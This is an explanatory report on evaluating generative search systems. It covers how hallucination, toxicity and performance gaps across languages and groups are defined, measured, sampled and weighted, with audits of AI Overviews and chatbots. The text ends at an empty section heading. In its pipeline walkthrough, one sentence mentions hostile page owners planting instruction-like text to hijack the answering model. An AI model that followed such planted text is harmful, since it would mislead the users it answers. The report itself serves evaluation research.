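# Measuring Hallucination, Toxic Output and Unequal Performance in Generative Search and Question Answering

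## How generative search works and where the harms arise

In generative search, a system answers a query by writing a new passage of text, usually from web pages that it has just fetched and that it cites. Examples include Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries that appear with its ordinary search results, Google's more conversational AI Mode, and OpenAI's ChatGPT when it searches the web. The writing comes from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible sequences of words.

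Three of the harms these systems can cause recur in the research. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, list hallucination, toxic output, and performance that differs across languages and demographic groups. Hallucination covers two faults that often occur separately: a claim that the cited sources do not support, and a false claim stated as fact. Toxic output is abusive, hateful or demeaning text in an answer. A performance gap exists when speakers of one language, or members of one group, get worse answers to comparable questions than others do.

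### How many people use it

In May 2026, Google's AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and its AI Mode more than 1 billion, according to a conference speech by Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). By July, Google had combined the two into a single search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Google's separate Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by late October (Xinhua, 2026, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*). ChatGPT had 1.2 billion by early November, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*), up from 1 billion two months before.

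Fry also put ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" at roughly a fifth of Google's, a figure that deserves some caution. Southern (2026) points out in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that web traffic data give a different picture. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The user counts also come from the companies themselves, and they can't meaningfully be added together because many people use several of these products.

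Surveys avoid that problem, though they depend on people remembering what they did. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes research in which 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine during the previous week. In the six countries with earlier data, 51% used a standalone AI system such as ChatGPT weekly. The share who had used generative AI to get information in the past week was 38%, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. A good deal of exposure is therefore incidental, since somebody who types a query into an ordinary search box has not necessarily chosen to consult a language model.

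With this many users, rare faults affect a lot of people. If every AI Overviews user saw just one answer a month, and one answer in a thousand contained a dangerous mistake, 2.5 million people would see such a mistake each month. (Both rates are invented for the arithmetic.)

### One query, from the search box to the screen

The account below uses an example query from Google's guide for website owners, "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", and mostly follows Google's description. Other products differ in the details, and a real system may run some of the steps at the same time or more than once.

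A generative search system first decides whether to write an answer. Google shows an AI Overview only when its software rates one as adding something to the ordinary results, and Google's *AI features and your website* tells site owners that the overviews often do not appear. ChatGPT makes a related choice between searching the web and answering from what the model learned in training. A wrong choice at this stage can cause harm, because a question about a current safety warning needs an up-to-date page, and some requests, such as those for methods of self-harm, call for a refusal. The decision also affects measured error rates. A system that answers only easy questions will look more accurate than one that attempts everything, even if the two use the same model.

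If the system goes ahead with answering the question about the lawn, the model generates several related queries, a technique that Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, these include queries about the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing weeds. Google's ranking systems then fetch relevant pages from its index, the stored record of the web that its crawlers have built. Fetching documents first and having a language model write from them is known as retrieval-augmented generation.

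Any fault in the pages can now pass into the answer. Some stored copies will be out of date, because Google may take from several days to several months to revisit a page. If a garden centre corrected its herbicide advice last week, the answer may still repeat the old advice, and a reader who follows the link will find different advice on the page. An evaluator must then decide whether to check the claim against the stored copy, which supports it, or the live page, which does not.

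A gardener who speaks a small language may also start to lose out at the retrieval stage. Mitra and colleagues cite work by Thompson and others, who found that the material people machine-translate into languages with little text online tends to be of low quality, probably because the aim is advertising revenue. A model that writes such a language fluently would still have poor pages to draw on. Good pages can also be missing because a site has opted out of Google's generative features, using a control that Google began testing in 2026 and describes in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Opting out doesn't affect the site's ranking elsewhere in search, so the best page on weeds might appear among the ordinary links but not be used in the answer. Some hostile page owners also attempt prompt injection, planting text that looks like an instruction in the hope that the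 model will follow it.

The model then writes an answer from the pages, a step Mitra and colleagues compare to the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes as each player whispers it to the next. If the pages recommend a herbicide without giving a dose, the model might add one, which is an unsupported claim even if the dose is correct. The model might also merge advice about two kinds of grass, so that a treatment safe for one appears safe for both. Even text copied word for word can mislead if it leaves out a warning from the next paragraph.

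Generative search can also copy abuse from its sources. Google's generative features can draw on blogs, videos and forum discussions, and some forum discussions contain insults. A model can also produce a slur that appears in none of its sources. The two cases need different remedies, so it helps to know which one occurred.

The pages cited in an answer may not all have been sources for it. According to Google, its models look for more supporting pages while a response is still being generated, which widens the set of links displayed. Some links may therefore point to pages that were matched to a sentence rather than used to write it. This seems harmless when the page supports the sentence, but the link looks the same on the screen as one to a page on the right topic that never mentions the dose stated in the answer.

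Products also commonly filter the query, the retrieved pages or the draft answer. These filters miss some of the material they should block, and Mitra and colleagues expect some to get through even when the model has been trained to refuse certain requests. They add that traditional search has the same problem, although its operators can usually find the gaps by checking the logs. Filters also block harmless material, and a crude one might reject a question about killing weeds beside a playground.

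Finally the answer reaches the reader, who will probably not check it and may well miss any remaining errors. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, only 4% regularly clicked through from AI-generated news to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Among people who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, as Simon reports. Yet 64% gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

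### Compared with a list of links, and with a model's memory

A ranked list of links has some of the same problems, since stale, abusive and badly translated pages can all rank highly. But a reader who opens a page can see who published it, read the relevant sentence in context, and compare the page with the next result. In generative search, the model takes over most of that work and can introduce writing and citation errors that a plain list cannot contain. The difference is not absolute, because search engines were already displaying short extracts as direct answers, and some of those misled people by leaving out the context.

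Mitra and colleagues take up a proposal from Kapoor and others to assess marginal risk, the risk that a new technology adds to what already exists. For generative search, the natural baseline is existing web search. If the top three ordinary results already recommend the wrong herbicide, the generated answer did not introduce the mistake, though it may well make it more convincing.

A model answering from memory retrieves no pages, so a page altered after its training cannot introduce errors into its answers, but it has no information beyond its training data. Mitra and colleagues expect the telephone effect to be stronger in this case. Without cited sources, an evaluator can check whether a claim is true but not whether the sources support it.

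Retrieval can reduce hallucination but does not eliminate it, partly because a model given retrieved pages can still fill gaps with what it learned in training. In practice, generative search answers often mix the two, and the text may not show which sentences came from the pages and which from training.

### Why testing the language model is not enough

A generative search system needs testing beyond its underlying model's scores on public benchmarks. Stanford's HELM, for example, scores language models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, efficiency, fairness, bias and toxicity. Such scores are useful for choosing a model, but benchmarks of this kind exist mainly to compare models with each other, as Mitra and colleagues stress, and may not cover what matters most in a particular application. A model with an excellent toxicity score may still repeat an insult from a forum page that was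 not part of the benchmark.

Google tells site owners that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques, so their answers and links vary. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* relays a Google engineer's description of AI Overviews as a feature on top of the older retrieval and ranking system, and of AI Mode as a bigger platform with new infrastructure, though it also runs on search. Users now see the two as one experience, but the underlying systems may still differ, so the model's name alone does not identify what an evaluator tested.

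If a system's index covers one language less thoroughly than another, its performance may differ between them even though the model is the same. Switching to a better model may well not fix the bad advice if the garden centre's outdated page stays in the index.

Testing the parts separately still helps to locate faults. ARES, a framework by Saad-Falcon and others for question answering with retrieval, scores whether the retrieved material is relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to that material, and whether the answer addresses the question. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) likewise considers tests of both the retrieval component and the whole system. But component scores cannot replace end-to-end results. An answer that faithfully repeats a relevant but mistaken page could do well on all three ARES scores and still harm someone who follows it.

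### Offline, online and human-assisted evaluation

Mitra and colleagues argue that a full picture of a system's impact needs offline, online and human-assisted evaluation. These categories overlap: when people label answers to a fixed set of questions, the evaluation is both offline and human-assisted. *SimLab* (Bernard, Balog and colleagues, 2025) defines "offline" more narrowly, as scoring by automatic metrics alone.

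An offline evaluation scores a system's answers to a fixed set of questions, without live users. Because the test is repeatable, evaluators can compare two versions of a system on the same five hundred questions before releasing either, and they can deliberately include rare and dangerous questions. However, the questions may not resemble what people ask. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, so a test set drawn from old search logs could miss much of current use. Automatic metrics commonly score one reply at a time and ignore the rest of the conversation, and Bernard and colleagues note that they do not always correlate well with user satisfaction. The results of a single run can also become outdated, because the model and the web keep changing.

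Online evaluation measures a deployed system through its real users, often with a randomized experiment that gives different people different versions. It captures the questions people actually ask and how those questions change over time. Bernard and colleagues consider it arguably the most reliable method, but also cumbersome and expensive, since it requires a working service with active users. In practice, that excludes most independent researchers. Online evaluation is also poor at detecting false claims, because a user who believes the wrong dose and leaves satisfied may look the same in the logs as one who got good advice. Clicks used to give search engines a noisy signal of quality, but Mitra and colleagues warn that conversational interfaces weaken this signal because people click less.

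In human-assisted evaluation, people judge answers, check an automatic judge, or try out the system in a study. They can notice problems that clicks don't reveal, such as a demeaning sentence or a cited page that never mentions the dose given in the answer. Human-assisted evaluation also includes human red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad output. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but gives little indication of how often ordinary users encounter it. User studies cost less than online evaluation because they are smaller, but Bernard and colleagues think they are nearly impossible to reproduce because nobody can control how participants behave. They propose simulated users as a partial remedy, but concede that realism is a problem.

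Language models increasingly judge search results as well as generate answers. Research reviewed in *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* indicates that they may be better than paid crowdworkers at basic judgements of whether a document is relevant to a query. The chapter argues that evaluation still needs to be grounded in human assessment, partly because a system might otherwise appear to be evaluating itself. The model's judgements also have to be checked, and checked again whenever the model changes.

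## Deciding what counts as harm and what to count

Before people or models can judge the answers, somebody has to decide what to look for. Two careful people may disagree about whether an answer contains a hallucination because one checks the cited pages and the other checks the facts. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) suggest borrowing a four-level method that social scientists use to measure contested ideas such as democracy and ideology.

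The broadest level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a word such as "toxic". Evaluators narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that ties the word to things they can observe. They then build measurement instruments, such as instructions for annotators, a classifier (a program that assigns labels) or a rule for combining scores. Finally, they apply the instruments to a set of answers to get the measurements.

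Wallach and colleagues work through the example of text that demeans social groups. The evaluators choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and search the research literature for patterns of demeaning language, like equating a group with an animal or a disease. They might then define the amount of demeaning text in an output as the total number of times these patterns occur. They decide only afterwards whether linguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers will count them. A disabled reader with no technical background can look at the list of patterns and object that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational". The reader would have much more trouble finding that gap in a trained classifier.

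Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it, without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, rely on crowdworkers but offer only a high-level definition of a stereotype. The workers therefore had to decide for themselves whether an accurate generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and if they disagreed, the score mixes two concepts.

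### Hallucination

Maleki and others surveyed fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent use of the word "hallucination", according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about what to compare an answer with.

An older approach, from work on automatic summaries and translation, compares the output with the source text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a herbicide dose the source doesn't give. This definition misses a mistake copied faithfully from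 a cited page. Checking the answer against real-world facts catches that mistake but accepts a correct claim that has no source.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how the two comparisons can produce opposite verdicts. A model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might call it correct. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state a reference world, which is what they treat as the truth, and a conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an answer counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is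 false.

Excluding unknown claims, as this rule does, can change a result a great deal. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims in a large sample of AI Overviews. The pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims, did not mention 7.0%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. With the cited pages as the reference world, the rule from Liu and colleagues would count the 2.7% and perhaps some of the 1.4%. An evaluator could defend a hallucination rate of either 3% or 11% for the same answers.

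Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, which would exclude "I don't know". Only 35% of the 91 papers they examined with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so. An evaluator who scores an assistant's "I'm not sure" as an error rates it no better than a confident false answer.

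Kim and colleagues also reword each question that the model got wrong. If the model answers any rewording correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion. If it answers none correctly and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. About ten rewordings give stable labels. These help developers choose a remedy, since changing the prompt may fix an illusion, but fixing a confabulation probably requires new information. The labels are less suitable for counting harm, because they describe the model's behaviour across all the rewordings. Under the formal definitions, if the model never gets the question right but admits ignorance in response to one rewording, the error is classed as "uncertainty", even if the person who asked the original question received a confident falsehood.

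None of these definitions covers omissions. An answer that leaves out a vital warning may contain no faulty claim. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit of baby care and pregnancy questions in which the vast majority of AI Overviews omitted basic medical safeguards. An evaluator who wants to measure such omissions needs a separate definition of a missing safeguard, with a list of what each answer should contain.

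A false claim also does more damage if people believe it and pass it on. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends measuring misinformation by checking outputs for accuracy, studying whether people find them believable, and tracing how they spread.

### Toxic output

For much of the past decade, researchers relied on Perspective API to define toxicity. It is a free classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw will shut down the API on 31 December 2026.

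Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues object that the same comment can repel some readers and attract others, and they cite evidence that toxic posts often hold people's attention. The definition fits generative search particularly badly, because someone reading a generated answer isn't taking part in a discussion.

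The classifier's published definition requires text to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, but the instructions let annotators apply the label if either was true, so the classifier learned a broader concept. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult in the last paragraph of a long answer would not have affected the score. Researchers then converted the score to a yes or no using a cut-off such as 0.7, often without reporting the cut-off.

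Narrower definitions exclude other harms. Hate speech targets people for protected characteristics such as religion or disability, so a count of hate speech leaves out an answer that calls the user an idiot. The list of demeaning patterns from Wallach and colleagues would cover a polite sentence comparing disabled people to objects, but it would miss common slurs unless somebody added them. Stigmatizing text can also be polite, and *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that toxicity scores barely separated stigmatizing texts from others, with an AUC of 0.60. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen stigmatizing text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.50.) An evaluator testing answers about schizophrenia would therefore need a separate measure of stigma.

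### Performance gap

To measure a performance gap, an evaluator has to choose which outcome to compare. If an assistant declines far more questions in Swahili than in English, it may make fewer false claims in Swahili but be less useful to Swahili speakers because it gives fewer correct answers. The gaps in false claims and correct answers would then favor different languages.

The difference between groups' rates of harm and the ratio of those rates can also give conflicting impressions of how unequal a model is. In *FairLens* (2026), a test of models that process images and text, one model's rates of adverse healthcare decisions differed by only 0.8 percentage points between racial groups, but the highest rate was nine times the lowest, which implies rates of about 0.9% and 0.1%. Another model had a difference of 11.8 points between genders but a ratio of only 1.3, because both rates were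 high. For a rare and serious harm, the ratio seems more informative about unfairness, while the difference better shows how many extra people are harmed. Neither measure shows whether a system serves everyone badly, since two groups that get equally bad answers have a difference of zero and a ratio of one.

When comparing many languages or groups, evaluators often report the best score minus the worst. This ignores the scores in between, so a system that fails in one language can have the same gap as a system that fails in twenty. Measures of overall spread, such as the Gini index, use all the scores but can be small even when that gap is large. *DEPART* (2026) found that even for the model with the lowest Gini index, the gap between its best and worst languages averaged about a third of its mean score.

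The best-minus-worst gap also grows with the number of groups, even if the system treats them all alike. *AgentFairBench* (2026) calculates that when group membership has no effect, the spread across six groups will be about 2.25 times the difference between two runs. This is consistent with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, for which the expected range of six scores is about 2.53σ and the expected difference between two is about 1.13σ, a ratio of about 2.24. An evaluator who compares the six-group spread with ordinary variation between two runs will therefore tend to mistake noise for discrimination.

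### Validity and reliability

A measurement is valid to the extent that it reflects the concept it is meant to measure, and reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) adapted both ideas from the social sciences to computing.

Comparisons of Perspective API scores over time can be unreliable because Jigsaw has retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that Pozzobon and others used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test texts. About 10,000 texts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in the toxicity part of HELM, although the models had not changed.

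In generative search, scores can vary because the judge is inconsistent or because the system is. An evaluator can test the judge by judging the same stored answers twice, then test the system by running the questions again. Another useful check is to reword the instructions to a model judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) does this and also estimates how much of the variation in a judge's scores reflects real differences in quality. It treats a share above 70% as acceptable, following a convention in psychology. That still leaves up to 30% as measurement error, which could easily hide a small difference between two systems.

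A reliable instrument can still be invalid. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective API scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and repeating the test would not have exposed the mistake. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence about validity, illustrated here with a count of demeaning text.

| Kind of validity | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Face | Ask colleagues and affected people whether the definition and results look reasonable |
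| Content | Ask experts whether the definition covers the important cases, and check that the instrument follows it |
| Convergent | Compare the results with those of a validated measure of the same or a similar concept |
| Discriminant | Check that the count differs from measures of other things, such as negative sentiment |
| Hypothesis | Check that the results fit something already known, such as that demeaning text draws complaints |
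| Predictive | See whether the count predicts something related, such as whether the query mentioned one of the groups |
| Consequential | Look for side effects, such as suppressing text that helps disabled people write about their own lives |

Many evaluators check an instrument only against human labels, which Wallach and colleagues consider far too narrow a test. The labels may share the instrument's faults. Many of the toxicity datasets used to test Perspective API were labelled under the same annotation scheme as its training data, so agreement with those labels showed only that the classifier had learned the scheme, which could itself be flawed.

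A measure can also be more valid for some groups than for others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) changes only the group named in a sentence and finds that hate speech classifiers apply different criteria to the two versions. If an evaluator used such a classifier to compare how a search engine writes about Muslims and Christians, part of any measured gap could come from the classifier.

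A measure that works in one setting needs to be tested again before it is used in another. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles on language model benchmarks and calls for better evidence that benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.

### Using AI to draft the definition

Writing a good definition is slow, which is one reason evaluators skip it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could provide a first draft. The model filled in a template of patterns with slots. For example, one pattern for hateful rhetoric is a text that mentions a target group and expresses hate towards it, with a list of possible groups and another of possible ways of expressing hate.

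One version of the system used a single prompt, and the other used several AI agents to review the literature, simulate an expert panel, and take turns drafting and criticising the definition. Agarwal and colleagues used both to define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, then compared the drafts with definitions they had reconstructed from published papers.

One expert for each concept scored the definitions from 1 to 5, with mixed results. For hate-based rhetoric, all three definitions got 1 for clarity, but both AI drafts got 3 for how finely they distinguished cases, while the reconstructed definition got 1. For digital empathy, the draft from the single prompt got 4 for clarity and the draft from the more elaborate system got 1. The main fault of the AI drafts was inconsistency. One omitted migration status from its definition of a target group but included it in the list of groups,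 and non-binary people appeared under both gender and gender identity, so an annotator would have had to guess which label to use.

Agarwal and colleagues also labelled the same texts under each definition to see how well one set of labels predicted another. Knowing the labels under one definition removed 35% to 51% of the uncertainty about the labels under another for hate-based rhetoric, and 12% to 32% for digital empathy. Reasonable-looking definitions of the same term can evidently lead to quite different data.

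This evidence is thin because the study involved only two experts, both co-authors, and did not test whether the drafts lead to better labelling. The system also ran on OpenAI's o3, now an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent. Even so, a flawed draft gives people something specific to argue about, and the multi-agent version keeps a record of its reasoning that they can inspect. Agarwal and colleagues stress that simulated experts cannot replace real ones or affected communities.

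### The unit and the denominator

After choosing a definition, an evaluator still has to decide what to count and what to divide by. Suppose 11% of claims are unsupported and each answer contains 13 claims, about the average Xu and colleagues found. If errors occur independently, all 13 claims are supported in 0.89^13, or about 22%, of answers, and the other 78% contain at least one unsupported claim.

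If errors cluster in a few answers, fewer than 78% of answers will have a problem. In the extreme case, where every claim in a bad answer is unsupported and every claim in a good answer is supported, only 11% would. The actual share was 58%. Differences in length probably explain some of the gap between 58% and 78%, because short answers offer fewer chances for error. If half the answers had 5 claims and half had 21, the average would still be 13, but independent errors would affect only 68% of answers. The errors also clearly clustered. In 205 answers, fewer than half the claims had support, which would rarely happen with independent errors except in very short answers.

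The same audit can therefore produce very different headlines:

| Count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, per claim | 10,816 of 98,020 | 11.0% |
| Claims that a cited page contradicts, per claim | 2,609 of 98,020 | 2.7% |
| Answers with any unsupported claim, per answer | 4,350 of 7,491 | 58.1% |
| Answers with support for fewer than half their claims, per answer | 205 of 7,491 | 2.7% |
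| Answers with any unsupported claim, per query | 4,350 of 55,393 | 7.9% |

The per-query rate is low because only 13.7% of the queries produced an AI Overview. Google could halve the rate by showing half as many overviews, without improving any of them. The rate also depends heavily on the mix of queries, since overviews appeared for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. If 58% of overviews had a fault in both groups, the rate would be about 38% for questions and 6% for other queries.

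A different weakness of per-claim rates is that padding improves them. An answer with two bad claims out of ten has a rate of 20%. Adding ten obvious true claims about grass cuts the rate to 10%, but the reader still gets the same two bad claims. The rate also depends on how finely the evaluator splits sentences. "This product kills clover and is safe on every lawn" could count as one false claim, or as one true claim and one false claim.

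A per-user rate requires a time period and an estimate of how much people use the system. If each answer independently has a 58% chance of containing an unsupported claim, about 99% of people who read five answers will meet at least one. This doesn't measure how much damage those claims do, so the calculation is more useful for rare and serious harms. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, somebody who reads 300 a year has a 26% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer in that year. In practice the risk will be uneven, because a person with a chronic illness may ask many questions of the kind the system gets wrong.

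A rate for toxic output means little unless the evaluator says whether the answers came from ordinary use or from red teaming. For performance gaps, the evaluator must decide whether to weight languages equally or by their number of users. If languages are weighted by users, good results in English can hide terrible ones in Icelandic.

Weighting errors by severity can change which system looks better. Suppose that, in a hundred answers each, system A makes 20 trivial errors and system B makes 3 trivial errors and 2 dangerous ones. If all errors count equally, A looks four times as bad. If a dangerous error counts as much as ten trivial ones, B is slightly worse, with 23 points to A's 20. If it counts as much as five, B scores 13 and is better again. Evaluators should therefore fix the weights before they see the results, and publish the unweighted counts too. The weights only compare harms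 with each other, so they don't determine how much harm is acceptable in exchange for a more useful answer.

The support categories used by Xu and colleagues don't measure how much harm an error could do. A cited page might contradict an answer about a film's release date, which hardly matters, while a herbicide dose that no page mentions could poison a dog.

### When harm depends on context

Some researchers doubt that a fixed definition can work for harms such as toxicity. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that toxicity is a property of the situation in which words are used, not of the words themselves. The law may protect a remark that a platform's rules prohibit, and two datasets may label it differently, without anyone being inconsistent. Classifiers given only the text make predictable mistakes, such as flagging people who reclaim a slur or argue against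 hate.

This is a strong objection to scoring sentences in isolation, but a definition can be explicit and still take context into account. An evaluator could count a slur that an answer uses in its own voice but exclude one that it quotes because the user asked what a politician said. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to use information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and to report when that information is missing. This is easier for generative search than for social media, because the speaker is always the system and the evaluator usually has the query and the cited pages. However, the evaluator generally doesn't know who the reader is, and an explanation of a slur may affect a linguist and a bullied teenager very differently.

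Affected communities can help write the rules. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with three communities to do this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, and discuss the tension between close participation and large-scale evaluation. The operator of a search engine in a hundred languages could not easily repeat this work for every group the engine mentions. Rates based on a different definition for each community would also be hard to compare.

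Annotators will still disagree about some answers after reading the same definition and context, and a majority vote hides that disagreement. If six out of ten annotators consider an answer demeaning, reporting the six-to-four split is more informative than just labeling the answer toxic, especially if the six belong to the group that the answer describes.

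## Choosing the questions and collecting the answers

Two American studies from 2026 found very different error rates in AI products' answers about elections. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two groups tested different products and may have defined errors differently, but they also asked different questions. States United asked how to register, when the primary was and where to vote. Forum AI's election questions were part of a set of more than 3,100 about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. An error rate for election questions depends on whose questions are asked, so neither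 figure applies to election questions in general.

### Where the questions come from, and whom they represent

A working product's query log is the most direct record of what people ask. A random sample from a week's log represents that week's queries but not its users, because someone who asks fifty questions is fifty times as likely to appear as someone who asks one. If duplicates are removed before sampling, the sample represents distinct queries, so one that a million people typed counts the same as one that a single person typed. Logs also contain private information and operators rarely share them, so outside evaluators mostly need substitutes.

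Public lists of trending searches are one source of questions. They show queries that have recently become much more common, so they are full of football results and celebrity deaths, and rarely include questions people ask every week, such as how to treat a child's fever. They suit evaluators who want to test how a system handles breaking news, but few others.

Another approach is to generate questions from official pages. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains 22,000 question-answer pairs generated this way from gov.uk, the British government's website. The method is cheap and supplies a reference answer with every question, but the questions reflect what the website covers more than what the people who need it would ask. For example, someone who doesn't know the name of a benefit may ask a question that no page would suggest.

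Experts can choose questions where a wrong answer would matter. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) used 26 questions from a group of more than 40 election officials and AI experts. One asked whether a voter in Texas could wear a MAGA hat to the polls, and all five models tested failed to explain that Texas bans campaign clothing at the polls. Because questions like these are chosen for their consequences rather than how often people ask them, the failure rate may be a poor guide to what a typical voter encounters.

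In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a trial in which reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several models just before publishing their article. The questions represent what a person might ask after seeing something suspicious online and wanting to know if it is true. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months, but its article on the trial doesn't give the total number of answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

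Some test questions contain a deliberate mistake. TechRound describes a test by the British consumer group Which? that mentioned a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, a kind of tax-free savings account. The real limit is £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the error. Such questions can be fair, because people do make these mistakes. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites, goes further and builds a monthly test entirely from provably false claims. This is a stress test, with questions very different from most of those users ask. Ten chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier.

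Evaluators often mix ordinary and adversarial questions, which is fine if they report the results separately. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 adversarial ones for each of ten states. If a chatbot got 4% of the ordinary questions wrong and 40% of the adversarial ones, the combined error rate would be 13%, which wouldn't describe any group of voters.

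Choosing questions because models fail them creates a similar problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used only seed questions that were easy for people and that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. This is an efficient way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions and may favor models that were not among the five.

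### Why old test collections don't work

Search researchers traditionally reuse their tests. A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and labels recording which documents are relevant to each query. One collection from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, has 43 queries, 8.8 million passages and 9,260 labels. Once people have made the labels, anyone can use them to score a new search engine with almost no extra work.

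Even before generative search, an engine tested against labelled passages might return one that nobody had labelled. Researchers call this a hole and usually treat the passage as irrelevant, which can underrate a better engine. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2024), in *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR*, point out that in generative search every answer is a hole, since the text may never have existed before. They propose keeping the queries and replacing the labels with criteria that a model judge can apply to any new answer, and they compare five ways of doing this.

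| Method | What the judge does | Needs an example of a good answer? | Can a person check the judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary relevance | Decides whether the answer is relevant | No | Yes |
| Graded relevance | Picks a grade, such as "highly relevant" | No | Yes, but people may interpret the grades differently |
| Subtopics | Decides whether the answer covers each item on a list | No | Yes, item by item |
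| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two answers | Yes | Yes |
| Embeddings | Converts both answers to lists of numbers and measures their similarity | Yes | Only indirectly |

For the query about a weedy lawn, the subtopics might be herbicides, removal without chemicals, prevention and timing. An answer that is relevant overall and covers three of them passes four of five checks and scores 0.8. This method seems the most useful for measuring harm, because a person can add a check, such as whether the answer warns about pets, to catch omissions. Pairwise preference fails when both answers are bad, because the judge can only choose between them.

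Like the ARES scores, none of the five methods tests whether an answer is true, which Arabzadeh and Clarke leave to a separate step.

Human assessment addresses the worry that a system is evaluating itself. Another response, from *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation*, is to think of the judge as "slow search". A public search engine has to respond in moments, while a judge can spend far more time and computing power on the same query, so the judge can be the better system. This helps less if both systems share blind spots.

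Test questions can become less useful over time. The correct answer to a question about a tax allowance can change every April, so each reference answer needs a date and a reviewer. Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because a system that searches the web may find it. In Full Fact's trial, some models gave corrected answers after the charity published its fact checks, and cited those fact checks. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions, which makes it harder for others to check the work but keeps the unreleased questions usable for longer.

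### Collecting the answers

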